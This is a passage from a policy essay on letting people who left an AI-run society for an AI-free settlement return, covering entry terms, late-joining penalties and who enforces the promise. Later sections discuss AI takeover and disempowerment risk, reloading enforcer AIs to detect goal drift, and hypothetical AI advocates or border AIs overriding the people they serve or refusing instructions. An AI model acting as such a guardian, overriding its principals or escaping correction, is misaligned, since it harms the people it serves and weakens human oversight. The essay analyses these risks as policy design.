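A drafter could make the framework more useful to her by counting the settlement as a member society from year 0, even if it never takes part in common decisions. The framework could also require at least one society to accept anyone all the others turn away. Ramsahoye favours a virtual parliament in which AI representatives speak for each culture, and the settlement's representative could look after its interests while the settlement was out of touch. But founders who moved away from AI might hate having an AI speak for them. They should be able to send a person instead, and the parliament would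 then have to slow down when that person spoke.

### Three forms of entry

A newcomer could become a full member at once, hold a transitional status for a time, or live first in a community that runs at human pace.

| Form of entry | What she gets on arrival | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | The same rights and duties as everyone else | No official can keep her waiting for her rights | She loses her savings through a contract she couldn't follow |
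| Transitional status | Some rights now and the rest later, with extra protection meanwhile | Mistakes cost her less while she learns | Officials never decide that she is ready |
| Intermediate community | A home in a town with human courts and short contracts | She can use its institutions immediately | Its residents get stuck there |

South Korea gives North Korean arrivals something close to full membership, along with temporary support. Its experience suggests that granting citizenship early is worthwhile, because nobody can then withhold it over a newcomer's poor job or strong accent. But a settler might unknowingly sign away far more than the deposit a North Korean loses on a bad lease.

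Children already have a kind of transitional status. In many countries a minor can cancel most contracts, which protects her but makes adults reluctant to deal with her. Landlords would similarly avoid a newcomer who could cancel her lease at any time. A public fund could repay landlords' losses, and this would not be expensive for a thousand newcomers.

A settler could have full rights from the first day and still have protections such as a month to cancel any contract, longer deadlines in court and a limit on what she can lose. She would decide when to give them up, so she would never have to prove to an official that she was ready. Some duties could reasonably wait, such as serving on a jury in a trial that moves too fast for her to follow.

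An intermediate community would go further and give her neighbours who live at her speed. It would work best if the thousand applicants came together, because a town needs enough people to keep a school and a court going. People already inside who dislike the pace of life in the wider society should be able to move in too, so that the town doesn't become a camp for settlers. Its courts would also need authority over companies outside the town, or a resident who bought medicine from one would be back under rules she couldn't follow.

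The town shouldn't be the only place where an unenhanced person can manage. Public offices everywhere could keep a service that works at human speed and open it to anyone who wants it. A settler who used it wouldn't stand out, and so would avoid some of the stigma Hough describes. People who had stopped partway through enhancement would probably use it too.

### When help becomes guardianship

An AI advocate could do for a newcomer what other people's advisers do for them. It could read a two-million-word lease, warn her that one clause lets the landlord move her to another city, and bargain to have it removed. This would solve much of the difficulty with contracts and courts, since most other tenants wouldn't read the lease themselves either. The advocate would help her less in social situations, such as a dinner party.

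South Korea assigns one or two settlement assistants to each new household of North Koreans. It also provides 900 police officers for their "personal protection", about one for every 35 registered North Koreans, and 65 employment counsellors, about one for every 485. Some newcomers may well need protection from the state they fled, but someone who tells a police officer about a family quarrel can't be sure what he will do with the information. A newcomer's advocate should work only for her and should not share what she says with border officials or landlords.

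The advocate becomes a guardian when its judgement replaces the newcomer's. Suppose she wants to rent a flat for its view, and the advocate thinks it is a bad bargain. An advocate gives its reasons but completes the lease if she still wants the flat, while a guardian refuses to complete it.

Yudkowsky ranks such disagreements by the distance between what a person wants now and her idealized values. The distance is short if she would readily agree once someone explained, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks people who help their friends should stay within the short distance, and that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

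That advice is for humans, and Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need different precautions. He sees little moral difference between a genie shooting a man and a genie warning him that his wish is dangerous, then granting it on his orders. An AI advocate has some of the genie's power, but it mostly handles ordinary matters such as flats and jobs, where a newcomer can recover from a mistake. In those matters it should accept her refusal. If she is about to sign something that could kill her or permanently alter her mind, it could reasonably pause and call a person she has chosen in advance.

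A newcomer may lose control of her decisions even if her AI advocate never overrules her. If its first 500 recommendations turn out well, she may accept the next one without thinking. An inspector would learn little from how often she agreed, because an excellent adviser and a manipulative one could both win her agreement every time. The inspector would learn more by asking her to explain a contract in her own words before she signs it, and by sometimes having an advocate from a different maker check it. She should also be free to change advocates, or to practise making small decisions without one.

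A few newcomers, such as an eighty-year-old founder with dementia who is waiting for treatment, will need a real guardian. A human court should appoint one only after a hearing at a pace the newcomer can follow, and only for particular decisions and a fixed period. It shouldn't appoint one merely because someone thinks slowly by the outside world's standards, since every unenhanced adult would then qualify.

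## Setting the price and conditions of return

People who have lived in the AI order since year 0 may feel that a late joiner owes them something. They took the first treatments, put up with the faulty early courts and paid for sixty years of repairs, and she would now benefit from all of this without having contributed.

### Letting others go first

If joining later is free, a cautious person can wait strategically, letting others bear the early risks and expenses and joining once the technology works. Suppose the first treatment to stop ageing kills 5% of the people who take it, and doctors can make it safe only after many people have tried it. Someone who expects fifty more good years from the treatment gives up 2.5 of them on average by going first, so she will wait only if the safe version is coming soon. If she expects 1,000 years, she gives up fifty on average. She could then sensibly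 spend decades in the settlement and come back once the treatment is safe, as long as she stayed alive. But if everyone reasons this way, nobody tries the treatment and it never becomes safe.

Charging latecomers makes waiting less attractive, but a charge large enough to outweigh fifty years of life would ruin most people. Paying those who go first would probably work better. Drug companies do this with healthy volunteers in early trials. Latecomers would then contribute through the same taxes as everyone else.

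A charge is also hard to justify if waiting burdened nobody. The founders were so few that their absence would hardly have delayed any testing. Someone who favours a charge can reply that everyone who stays away could say the same, and that a general rule has to allow for millions doing so. But by year 60 people will know whether too few came forward early, and the drafters could make any charge depend on that. A superintelligence might also find a treatment's faults without risking anyone's life.

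The settlers might even have done the others a service. If the AI order had failed in year 20, the settlement would have been one of the few places where people still knew how to grow food and run a court without AI.

Many founders would have moved even if the treatment had been perfectly safe. Officials can't easily tell a woman who moved because she loved village life from someone who was waiting for a better version. Most applicants had no early choice. If the thousand have the same mix of ages as the settlement, only about 25 were adults in year 0.

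### Medicare's penalty for joining late

The United States already charges people extra for joining part of its federal health insurance late. Medicare, which is mainly for people aged 65 and over, includes voluntary coverage for doctors' services and outpatient care, called Part B. People can sign up for it without penalty during the seven months around their 65th birthday. After that, according to Medicare's web page *Avoid late enrollment penalties*, they pay an extra 10% for each full year they could have had Part B but didn't, usually for as long as they keep it.

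The standard premium is $202.90 a month in 2026 and rises to $209.40 in 2027, according to *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026), a fact sheet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Someone who joins seven years late pays 70% more, or about $356 a month in 2027.

If the standard premium stays at *P* a month, a person who waits *n* years avoids 12*nP* in premiums and then pays a penalty of 1.2*nP* a year. However long she waited, the penalty cancels her savings after ten years, and she keeps paying it. A founder who faced the same rule after sixty years would pay seven times the standard premium, about $1,466 a month.

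According to AARP, an organization for older Americans, the penalty exists to stop people from waiting to enroll until they need expensive care. If people could join an insurance pool on the day they fell ill, mostly ill people would pay in and premiums would soar. But *Beneficiary enrollment in Medicare* (2019), a report by MedPAC, an agency that advises Congress, points out that Part B premiums, unlike those in a private insurance pool, cover only a quarter of expected costs. Taxpayers subsidize the rest, so even a fairly healthy person who joins on time is likely to cost the programme more than she pays. Someone who stayed out for seven years must therefore pay a penalty even though she may well have saved taxpayers money.

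Nobody calculated the 10% from what late joiners cost, either. Robert Myers, the Social Security Administration's chief actuary when Medicare began, wrote that it was "arbitrarily set". MedPAC says nobody knows whether the penalty leads some people to delay even longer. For the settlement, that possibility may be the most serious objection to a charge that grows every year. A founder who regrets the move in year 3 may put off asking to return because of the bill, and by year 10 the bill is more than three times as large.

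Exemptions from Medicare Part B's late-enrollment penalty mostly cover people who had other insurance or a good reason for being late. People with health insurance through their own or a spouse's current job can wait without penalty, and so can some international volunteers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Part B*. Former prisoners get a special period to join. The National Council on Aging warns that veterans who rely on the veterans' health system get no exemption. If a state pays a poor person's premium, the penalty ends and doesn't return when the help stops.

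Immigrants' years abroad don't count either. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Medicare Part B Premium Penalties* (2026), an audit of how the Social Security Administration applies the rule, explains that the period for joining starts only when a newcomer first meets Medicare's conditions, such as living in the country lawfully. Someone who arrives at 70 doesn't owe for the five years since she turned 65. By the same logic, a person born in the settlement shouldn't owe for years when she couldn't have joined.

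In 2021, 779,400 people, about 1.3% of those enrolled, paid the Part B penalty, according to AARP. They paid 27% more on average than they would have without it. The Medicare Rights Center's *Improving the Part B Late Enrollment Penalty* (2024) reports that 2.5% of American Indian and Alaska Native enrollees, 2.1% of Hispanic enrollees and 1.6% of Black enrollees paid it, compared with 1% of White enrollees. In Puerto Rico the share was nearly 5%. Social Security recipients there have to sign up for Part B themselves, whereas officials automatically enroll recipients in the fifty states.

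We can't tell from these figures why each person was late, but the Puerto Rican figure is hard to explain by strategic waiting. MedPAC estimated that up to a fifth of those paying the penalty may not have known about it when they turned 65. In a sample of 200 late enrollees from 2023 and 2024, the auditors found that officials had mishandled 23 applications, which suggests about 12,000 errors among the 101,516 people in the same position. One 74-year-old woman paid about $2,600 that she didn't owe. The auditors also found that none of the 200 enrollment notices explained the penalty.

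A settler cut off from news would be even more likely to face a charge they hadn't known about. If the drafters want a charge, they should apply it only to people who demonstrably knew about it when they decided to stay away.

### The Amish exemption from Social Security

Amish people who refuse Social Security can later come back without paying a penalty. Workers pay a tax that funds Social Security pensions for retired and disabled people and for the families of workers who die. Applicants for an exemption must belong to a religious group that opposes insurance and has looked after its own dependent members continuously since 1950, according to the Social Security Administration's *Are members of religious groups exempt from paying Social Security taxes?* Generally, only Amish and Mennonite congregations qualify. In return for the exemption, applicants give up all Social Security benefits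 and Medicare's hospital insurance, under the regulation published by FindLaw.

The exemption ends only when the person leaves the group or stops following its teachings, or when the group no longer qualifies. She can then earn benefits like anyone else. Her self-employment income counts toward them from the year she leaves, and her wages count from the following year. She owes nothing for the exempt years, but her earnings from those years don't count, according to the Social Security Administration's *Filing Dates, Effective Dates and Termination of Exemption* (2024).

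The benefits she can still earn depend mostly on her age. A retirement pension requires about ten years of work, and its size depends on a worker's 35 highest-earning years. A woman who leaves the Amish at twenty-five has time to earn a full pension, but one who leaves at sixty has to work until seventy to get any pension of her own. The same ten years would give her free hospital insurance under Medicare. With less than seven and a half years of work, she would normally have to pay $597 a month for it in 2027, according to CMS.

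A rule like this would suit a thirty-year-old from the settlement but would be nearly useless to an eighty-year-old founder, especially if AI had eliminated the paid work people need to earn benefits. A drafter who copied the rule should make basic support start on arrival.

The exemption also causes trouble for people who never left. Many Amish people work for outside employers, who have to deduct the tax because wages are exempt only if the employer qualifies too. The Akron Legal News reports that officials routinely deny these workers benefits when they retire, even though many had received statements of their future benefits. In one example from the Social Security Administration's guidance, a worker with unbroken earnings since 1967 got nothing because the exemption had formally ended only in 1995. The guidance is more lenient toward people who left the church without telling the tax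 authorities, allowing officials to accept the actual date of departure if earnings records support it.

Applicants give up only their own benefits, so an Amish father can't sign away his daughter's future pension. But his choice may still harm her, because if he dies young, she gets no survivor's benefit based on his earnings.

### Britain's return to Horizon Europe

Britain's case was a negotiation between governments. Countries outside the EU can pay to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Britain joined on January 1, 2024, three years late. Physics World reported that talks had stalled over how much Britain should pay after missing so much of the programme.

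Britain paid nothing for the years it missed in Horizon Europe. The UK government's *UK joins Horizon Europe under a new bespoke deal* also describes an automatic refund if British scientists receive significantly less than the country puts in, since they would need time to get back to winning grants. In VLAIO's *Questions and Answers on the UK's association to Horizon Europe and Copernicus*, the European Commission estimates that Britain contributes an average of almost €2.6 billion a year, including its share of Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation programme.

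British researchers didn't get everything back. Guidance from UKRI, the country's main research funder, states that British institutions can't lead consortia under the 2021, 2022 or 2023 calls for proposals. The British government had to fund some researchers itself through a national guarantee.

The EU had kept Britain out during a dispute over trade rules for Northern Ireland, as Smout and Muvija M reported for Reuters, so Britain had not exactly opted out. It would have been odd to charge Britain for those years. It would also be odd to charge a settler for five years in which their request sat on an official's desk.

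Britain could also offer billions of euros a year. A settler who asks to return has almost nothing to bargain with, so her terms need to be in the agreement from year 0. The refund is worth copying if newcomers pay taxes for services they can't yet use.

A fair price for returning may not stay affordable, though. Times Higher Education's *UK ‘will have to cut research budgets’ to join Horizon successor* (2026) reports a multibillion-pound gap in the projected cost of Britain joining the next programme, and says some researchers doubt that full membership is worth it.

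### What people owe for their choices

In "What Is Equality?" (1981), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave an influential defence of making people bear the consequences of their choices. He separated the results of gambles that people choose to take from bad luck they couldn't avoid. He thought people should bear the burden of the life they choose, measured by what others give up so that they can live it.

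On that measure, the founders may owe very little. An eighty-year-old who spent sixty years in the settlement used none of the outside world's hospitals or roads, and people outside could use whatever she left behind. If she took land that others wanted, she owes something for that. A cure's great value to her doesn't justify charging her a fortune, because her gain isn't a cost to anyone else.

Elizabeth Anderson objected in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that anyone who holds people strictly responsible for their choices would have to leave a reckless, uninsured driver to die at the roadside. She argued that a democracy owes its members what they need to live as equals throughout their lives, however foolishly they have chosen. A founder might then fairly have a smaller house than her neighbours, but she should still have a full vote and medical care.

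Early joiners could complain, with some justification, that this lets careless people live off careful ones. But governments can charge for a choice without abandoning the person who made it, as they do when they tax cigarettes and still treat smokers for lung cancer.

Neither argument for charging founders applies to their children. Locke wrote in *Two Treatises of Government* that a man's promises bind him but not his children. Parents' choices do often leave their children worse off. If a man gambles away his savings, his daughter inherits nothing and has no claim against the winner. But she keeps her citizenship and her place at school, and in most countries she doesn't have to pay his remaining debts out of her own money. Similarly, the founders' grandchildren might inherit less of the reserved share because the founders spent it, but nobody should charge them for the founders' choices.

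A person born in the settlement eventually makes her own choice. If she spent a year outside at eighteen, knew the terms, had the money to leave and stayed until she was fifty, she chose at least as freely as the founders did. Early joiners could reasonably ask why she should get better terms than they do. The drafters could treat her as a founder from the day she had a real chance to leave. But the outside world should have to prove that she had that chance, because it will have better records and more lawyers.

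### Six possible terms

The illustrative sums below compare an eighty-year-old who chose the settlement at twenty with a thirty-year-old who was born there in year 30. They assume a back-payment of $5,000 a year and a surcharge that follows Medicare's rule of 10% for each year.

| Terms | The founder, aged 80 | The woman born there, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry | She pays nothing toward the early risks | She pays nothing for a choice she didn't make |
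| Back-payment | $300,000, or about $1.8 million with 5% interest | $60,000 without interest if the count starts at eighteen |
| Permanent surcharge | Seven times the standard rate | 2.2 times the standard rate, counting from eighteen |
| Five-year waiting period | She may die before it ends | She loses five years, and her baby may miss a treatment |
| Deadline in year 20 | She had twenty years to decide | It passed ten years before her birth |
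| Required enhancement | She may stop caring about the village she built | She has to alter her mind because of where her parents lived |

Back-payment would charge the founder for sixty years of taxes without crediting her for the sixty years of services she missed. If the AI order pays every citizen a dividend, a full settlement might leave it owing her money. Britain's terms for Horizon Europe, with no payment and no benefits for the missed years, are simpler and probably closer to fair.

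A person under a permanent surcharge never finishes paying for one decision. Medicare has a milder version for the few people who have to buy its hospital insurance, who pay 10% extra for only twice as many years as they missed. Even that would be too long for the founder, who would still be paying at age two hundred. A single charge with a fixed maximum would be better, because she could work out in year 3 what changing her mind would cost.

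A waiting period discourages people from joining only when they fall ill, but it does so by leaving ill people without treatment. A waiting period is easier to defend for decisions that can wait. The outside world might reasonably make a newcomer wait a year before she can sell land from the reserve, while giving her a doctor and a home on the first day.

A deadline for return would help the people inside plan, since they couldn't otherwise know how long to keep land and houses empty. The drafters could meet that need by letting claims to particular plots expire, with compensation from the fund, while setting no deadline on the right to enter. A deadline on entry would also bring a rush of frightened people in its last month, some of whom would have been happier staying outside.

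Required enhancement is the harshest of the six terms because it can't be undone. Supporters could argue that unenhanced newcomers endanger other people or slow them down. The danger is a good reason for narrow rules. Countries already require some travellers to be vaccinated, and a person who can't react fast enough to fly an aircraft safely shouldn't fly one. Slowness is a weaker reason, since a rich society can afford to provide some slower service in its public offices. If the outside world could require people to change their memory in exchange for a home, those with the least power to refuse would risk losing their earlier selves, as Agar fears.

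Anyone born in the settlement, or who came as a child, should therefore enter free, at least until she has had a real chance to leave as an adult. For founders, the drafters could allow a single charge, limited to costs that their absence can be shown to have imposed on others. It should come out of the founder's own part of the reserve and never delay her medical care. With perhaps 25 such founders among the thousand applicants, calculating the charge may well cost the outside world more than the charge brings in.

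## Deciding who keeps the promise and checking that it is kept

Even if the drafters agree on fair terms in year 0, by year 60 they may have died, left office or changed their minds. The thousand applicants will then depend on whoever runs the border, and those officials must be willing to let them in and still have the means to do it.

### Would the way back stay open by itself?

An optimist can argue that nobody needs a written promise, because a kind and very rich society would take in a thousand strangers anyway and hardly notice the expense.

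In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, Kaarel partly agrees, conceding that an AI order good enough to keep a galaxy available for people who want to live without AI would probably offer them better options too. Kaarel also sees a tension in trusting an AI with everyone's future while fearing that it would consider one galaxy too much to give up.

But a service can lapse from disuse even if nobody has turned against the settlers. Suppose a return depends on five services, such as transport and a doctor who can treat an unenhanced body, and each has a 1% chance of lapsing every year. If nobody checks them, the chance that all five still work in year 60 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If an inspector tests them every year and gets any failure repaired, the chance is 0.99^5, or about 95%. Funai keeps trained staff near isolated peoples for much the same reason.

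Attitudes can change too, and a written promise then matters most if the AI order is neither excellent nor terrible, because an excellent one would let the settlers in anyway and a terrible one would ignore the promise. A government between these extremes would keep a promise it would never have made itself, as many governments today pay pensions that an earlier parliament granted and the current one would not propose. Superintelligence might make very good and very bad outcomes more likely than they have been in the past, which would make the promise less likely to matter. But writing it takes so little effort that even a modest chance of a middling outcome justifies it.

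### Kaarel's case for a promise that will probably fail

Kaarel doesn't expect anyone to keep the promise of an AI-free galaxy. Kaarel thinks that if an AI improves itself until it outpaces humanity, the option will disappear, and the builders' efforts to protect it will hardly change the odds. Kaarel expects AI companies to create alien minds that disempower humanity, and so gives less than a 1% chance that everyone now alive will end up controlling even the small minimum share of resources that the proposal asks for.

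Kaarel still wants developers to adopt the goal, mainly because it would make them think harder about what they are starting. To keep the galaxy safe, an AI would have to do something difficult, precise and humane "across more than trillions of years of development". A developer who pictures that task may see that behaving nicely in familiar situations and writing good essays on ethics isn't enough. Kaarel hopes the developer would then decide not to go ahead.

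The goal also commits developers to a moral position, because they can't promise every living person a human future while believing, as some people do, that it would be fine for smarter or happier beings to replace humans. Kaarel adds that whoever ends the human era for everyone should at least let each person continue it.

The same exercise works for rejoining. A developer could ask whether the AI would still admit the great-grandchild of someone who rejected it, in year 1000, when nobody inside remembers why the settlement exists. But a family that moves to the settlement relying on the promise of readmission has made a serious mistake if the chance of anyone honouring it is 1%. Drafters who share Kaarel's pessimism should warn the founders before they leave.

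### What CEV would leave open

Entrusting the promise to CEV looks safer, because Yudkowsky designed it to be cautious about closing off options. Where nobody can predict what humanity will decide, the AI should leave the options open and wait. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

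By the same reasoning, CEV might readily stop someone from scrapping the last ship to the settlement but be less likely to build a new one. That would help the settlers much more if a working way back existed in year 0 than if someone had to create it later.

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is an "escape hatch". He criticizes other proposals for AI morality for ignoring "Singularity Regret", in which humanity spends eternity wishing the programmers had done something differently. Under CEV, if the whole arrangement conflicts with humanity's idealized values, the system replaces itself with something people would prefer, or shuts down. It also changes the rules now if people would predictably be horrified later.

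Only humanity as a whole can use the escape hatch. An individual settler who hates the result can't use it to leave, nor can her daughter use it to return. The founders are such a small part of humanity that their regret could change the system only if it also counted under other people's idealized values.

Yudkowsky thought that giving each person an AI that follows her own idealized values could make sense as a final arrangement but not as a starting point. He called the move from a collective system to an individual one "a one-way hatch". A collective system can decide to become individual, but once everyone has a separate system, nobody has the authority to rewrite the rules for how those systems interact, so any mistake in those rules is permanent. The programmers would also have to decide in advance who counts as an individual. Yudkowsky's example is a six-month-old infant, whose mind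 contains no plan to become an adult. An AI that followed only what it found in her mind might turn her into something that isn't human.

This means the collective could grant the settlers an individual right to return, but the settlers could not claim one if the collective refused. If the idealized wishes of 80% of humanity formed one bloc and those of the other 20% formed another, the larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller, which Yudkowsky calls "a real possibility".

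A questioner objected that a minority might want power only over its own members. Yudkowsky answered that this already assumes an individual system, and that programmers who built it in would be choosing libertarianism for all of humankind. He also expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. But he guessed that CEV's successor would include a bill of rights, which might bind every later system. That bill could include a right to return, but nobody can promise the founders that it will.

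The essay considers one more safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the system starts and could approve or veto it, but not amend it. Few people in that position would veto cures for billions because 10,000 settlers lacked a way home.

Yudkowsky is right that permanent rights are easy to get wrong. For example, a right for "people who opted out" would exclude their children for as long as it lasted. But wrongly leaving out a right to return would be much worse than including one that humanity later thinks unnecessary. An unnecessary right would make the outside world admit some people it didn't have to, while wrongly omitting the right would make some people spend their whole lives in a place they want to leave. So even someone who shares Yudkowsky's caution has good reason to put the right in writing, as long as later generations can correct the wording.

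### When the AI stops counting someone

Opting out could also remove a person from the AI's goals. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) proposes an AI that learns what every human values by observing and talking with each person. The AI then tries to raise average satisfaction, giving extra weight to improving the lives of the least satisfied. Hibbard admits this is "extremely intrusive" and suggests two levels of opting out.

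At level 1, a person doesn't talk with the AI, but it still observes her and counts her values, perhaps less accurately than other people's. At level 2, it observes her only incidentally, for example when someone it is watching speaks to her, and it leaves her values out of its goals. She has no direct influence on what it does, and only other people's compassion protects her.

Suppose a woman in the settlement asks to return. Coming back is worth 10 points to her, but it would make her street a little more crowded, and 1,000 future neighbours would lose 0.005 points each, or 5 in total. If we ignore the extra weight for the least satisfied, an AI that counts her points lets her in. If she chose level 2, the AI leaves her 10 points out of the sum. Her sister would gain 2 points from seeing her again, but that is less than the neighbours' 5, so the AI keeps her out, even though nobody involved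 dislikes her and she may have chosen level 2 only for privacy.

It would be unwise to rely on the sympathy of powerful people who have never met a settler, although compassion could be enough. Hibbard thinks the most likely future is one in which the most intelligent people look after everyone else's physical needs. But the book also cites experiments in which people with social power sought less information about others and were more likely to stereotype them.

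An AI should therefore still give weight to the wishes of people who have opted out, since wanting privacy doesn't mean giving up protection. But it can't do this without knowing what they want, and some may have left because they didn't want an AI to guess. They could give their settlement's go-between a short written statement of their wishes and renew it every few years. If someone writes nothing, the AI could assume, without watching them, that they want to stay safe and be able to return.

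People inside might also object to absent settlers influencing rules that settlers don't live under. That objection is fair for rules about parks or television, so settlers could have full weight in decisions that affect the settlement or the way back, and none in the rest. A right to return should also limit what the AI may do in pursuit of its goals, so that mild objections from many people can't override it.

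### An AI that guards the agreement

A more direct approach is to have an AI enforce the agreement. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a government could make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, give the AI enough power to do so, and store copies in several places. Because AIs change as they learn, the government would also reload the original from time to time to check that the current enforcers still had the same goals.

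Two countries could protect a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. The settlement's agreement is a kind of treaty, but settlers without AI could not inspect the outside world's systems themselves. They could at least keep a digital fingerprint of the original AI, a short code that would show whether someone had altered the copy before reloading it. An inspector they trusted would have to check the copy against the code.

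The inspector could then give the original and the current AI the same 1,000 past applications. If the original would admit 980 people and the current one only 700, the AI's judgment has changed, possibly for the better. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists among them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI from year 0 might also refuse people for reasons that later seem shameful. A disagreement should therefore lead to a hearing before human judges, and applicants should get the more generous answer in the meantime.

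The technology that could let people return even centuries later could also be used to keep them out. Forethought expects people to design the preferences of most new minds, so a whole population might sincerely agree that nobody should return. People may also be able to fix their own beliefs so firmly that no evidence can change them. And if nobody has to die, the minister who signed the agreement may still be in office in year 60. She would remember exactly what it meant, but she might still resent the founders for leaving.

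Temporary control can become permanent through repeated extensions. Forethought describes a government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". An official who suspends returns for a year while the border office reorganizes could likewise end up banning them permanently, one extension at a time. The agreement should set an end date for every suspension and require the settlement's consent to extend it.

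The agreement may have to be made before superintelligence exists, even though a superintelligence would draft a better one than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some problems can't be left for superintelligence to solve later. Agreements to share power, for example, may be feasible only before rapid AI progress begins. The paper also predicts that AI will fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If that pace lasted for sixty years, the promise would have to survive at least six centuries' worth of change, and hardly any contract from the 1420s still binds anyone.

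### Should the promise ever expire?

A permanent promise seems to conflict with the advice to keep options open. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a nearly ideal future without having settled what that future is. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do in life can still get a good education. A viatopia would keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

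A right to return fits this idea well, because people can try one way of life and later report on it to those who chose another. But a society can still have many possible futures when one of its members has only one. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and distributions of power can all become locked in. They are concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, so whoever drafts a right to return also has to consider the prospects of each person who applies.

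*How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws expire unless lawmakers renew them, perhaps every 20 years. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. It also describes how Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Negotiations for definitive agreements started after five years, and the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

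Jefferson's rule would be dangerous for the settlement because the promise would come up for renewal every 19 years, or three times before year 60. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all three pass is 73%. Over 1,000 years, the promise would need 52 renewals, and the chance that all of them pass is 0.4%. The people who would lose most from a failed vote would also be away during it.

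The essay suggests that a law could instead expire once computers have done a certain amount of work. This would be even worse for the settlers, because a fast AI society might do that much work in an afternoon. The agreement should measure time in calendar years.

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, is more hopeful about short commitments. A country that pauses AI development for a month may realize during that month that it needs longer, and extend the pause. Similarly, the outside world could promise to let people return for ten years, see that this did no harm, and then promise fifty. A commenter replied that the decision-makers' motives may change during each period, so nothing ensures that they will keep extending the commitment. The commenter added that a series of ever longer constitutions looks like a gradual slide into lock-in. A simpler objection is that the founders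 must decide in year 0 whether to leave, before they know whether the promise will be extended.

The drafters could make the right permanent while leaving its details open to revision. Medical procedures, forms and the management of the fund would come up for review every 20 years, and the old version would stay in force until both sides agreed on a new one. The outside world could also stop offering the right to people who leave in future, but it couldn't withdraw it from anyone already in the settlement or from their descendants. The people with most at stake in year 60 would be the living people asking to come in, so keeping the right wouldn't simply let the dead govern the living, as Jefferson feared.

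### What AI companies say now

The companies that build today's models have published principles that bear on this, though not with absent people in mind. Anthropic wants its current models not to undermine appropriate human oversight "during the current phase of development". In its constitution for Claude, it also asks the model to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and says that giving AI power that people can't take back should be avoided for now. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* emphasizes autonomy. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality "at a very broad level".

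Both approaches are reasonable protection against a company imposing one way of life on everybody, but they do less for a settler, who is neither a user nor a customer. Suppose a government uses such a model to run the border and tells it to stop processing applications. A model that defers to the people instructing it has a reason to comply. A model with firm moral views might refuse, but it might also decide that a particular settler would be better off staying where she is. The agreement should therefore specify who may instruct the border AI and forbid any single government from ordering it to stop processing applications.

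In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi expects Anthropic's document to need revision as circumstances change, and thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult. That makes sense for rules about a technology that advances every month, but the settlers need terms that are very hard to withdraw as well as easy to improve.

### What an auditor should check

The settlement and the outside world could each appoint an auditor, and the two auditors could publish a joint report every year. They don't need to understand how a superintelligence thinks to find out whether people who ask to return get home.

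| What to check | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Trial returns | How many volunteers try to return, and how many have a home outside three months later | All the volunteers are young and healthy |
| Time to admission | Days from the first request to arrival, including people still waiting | The average falls while the oldest cases stay open |
| Refusals | The written reason for each one, any appeal, and every request that someone withdrew | Officials give the same vague reason again and again |
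| The reserve | Its share of the outside economy, who controls it, and whether a test payment arrives | It grows in money but shrinks as a share |
| Gaps after ten years | Health, income, housing and friendships of people who returned | The survey leaves out those who went back or died |
| Complaints | Who complained, to whom, how long an answer took, and what changed | Nobody ever complains |

A few successful trial returns can't rule out a substantial failure rate. If one volunteer a year tries to return for 60 years and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost 5%, because a system that bad would produce 60 successes in a row about one time in twenty. With only 20 successful trials, it could be 14%. The auditors should therefore choose difficult cases, such as an eighty-year-old, a couple with a baby, a woman born in the settlement who has no papers, and a man who has quarrelled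 with its council. Border officials shouldn't know which applicants are volunteers. A superintelligent border system might identify them anyway, so the auditors should also compare the volunteers' treatment with everyone else's.

An average can leave out the people who wait longest. Suppose 900 of the thousand applicants get in after 30 days and the other 100 are still waiting two years later. An auditor who sees only the average wait among those admitted, 30 days, would not learn about the 100. Each wait should be measured from the day a person first asks anyone for help to leave, because otherwise an official could keep her out of the figures by refusing to accept her form.

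After ten years, the auditors should compare people who returned both with their new neighbours and with similar people who stayed in the settlement. A woman who returned might earn half as much as her neighbours but be much healthier than her cousins in the settlement. The outside world should try to reduce the earnings gap, but coming back hasn't made her worse off. If she is doing worse than her cousins, the auditors should find out whether the outside world broke a promise to her or promised something it couldn't deliver.

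Anyone whom officials refuse should be able to complain to a human judge who doesn't work for the border office. Her relatives outside should be able to complain for her, in case she can't get a message out. The settlement's council should be able to complain about outsiders who pressure residents to leave. The border AI shouldn't decide complaints about itself. Hibbard expects the most intelligent minds to discuss humanity's future in languages that ordinary people can never learn, so the agreement should guarantee each applicant a hearing in her own language and at her own speed.

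The judge also needs the power to admit her, pay her from the reserve and order officials to change their procedures. If nobody answers her complaint within 30 days, she should get in provisionally while the case continues. The border office would then have a reason to answer on time.
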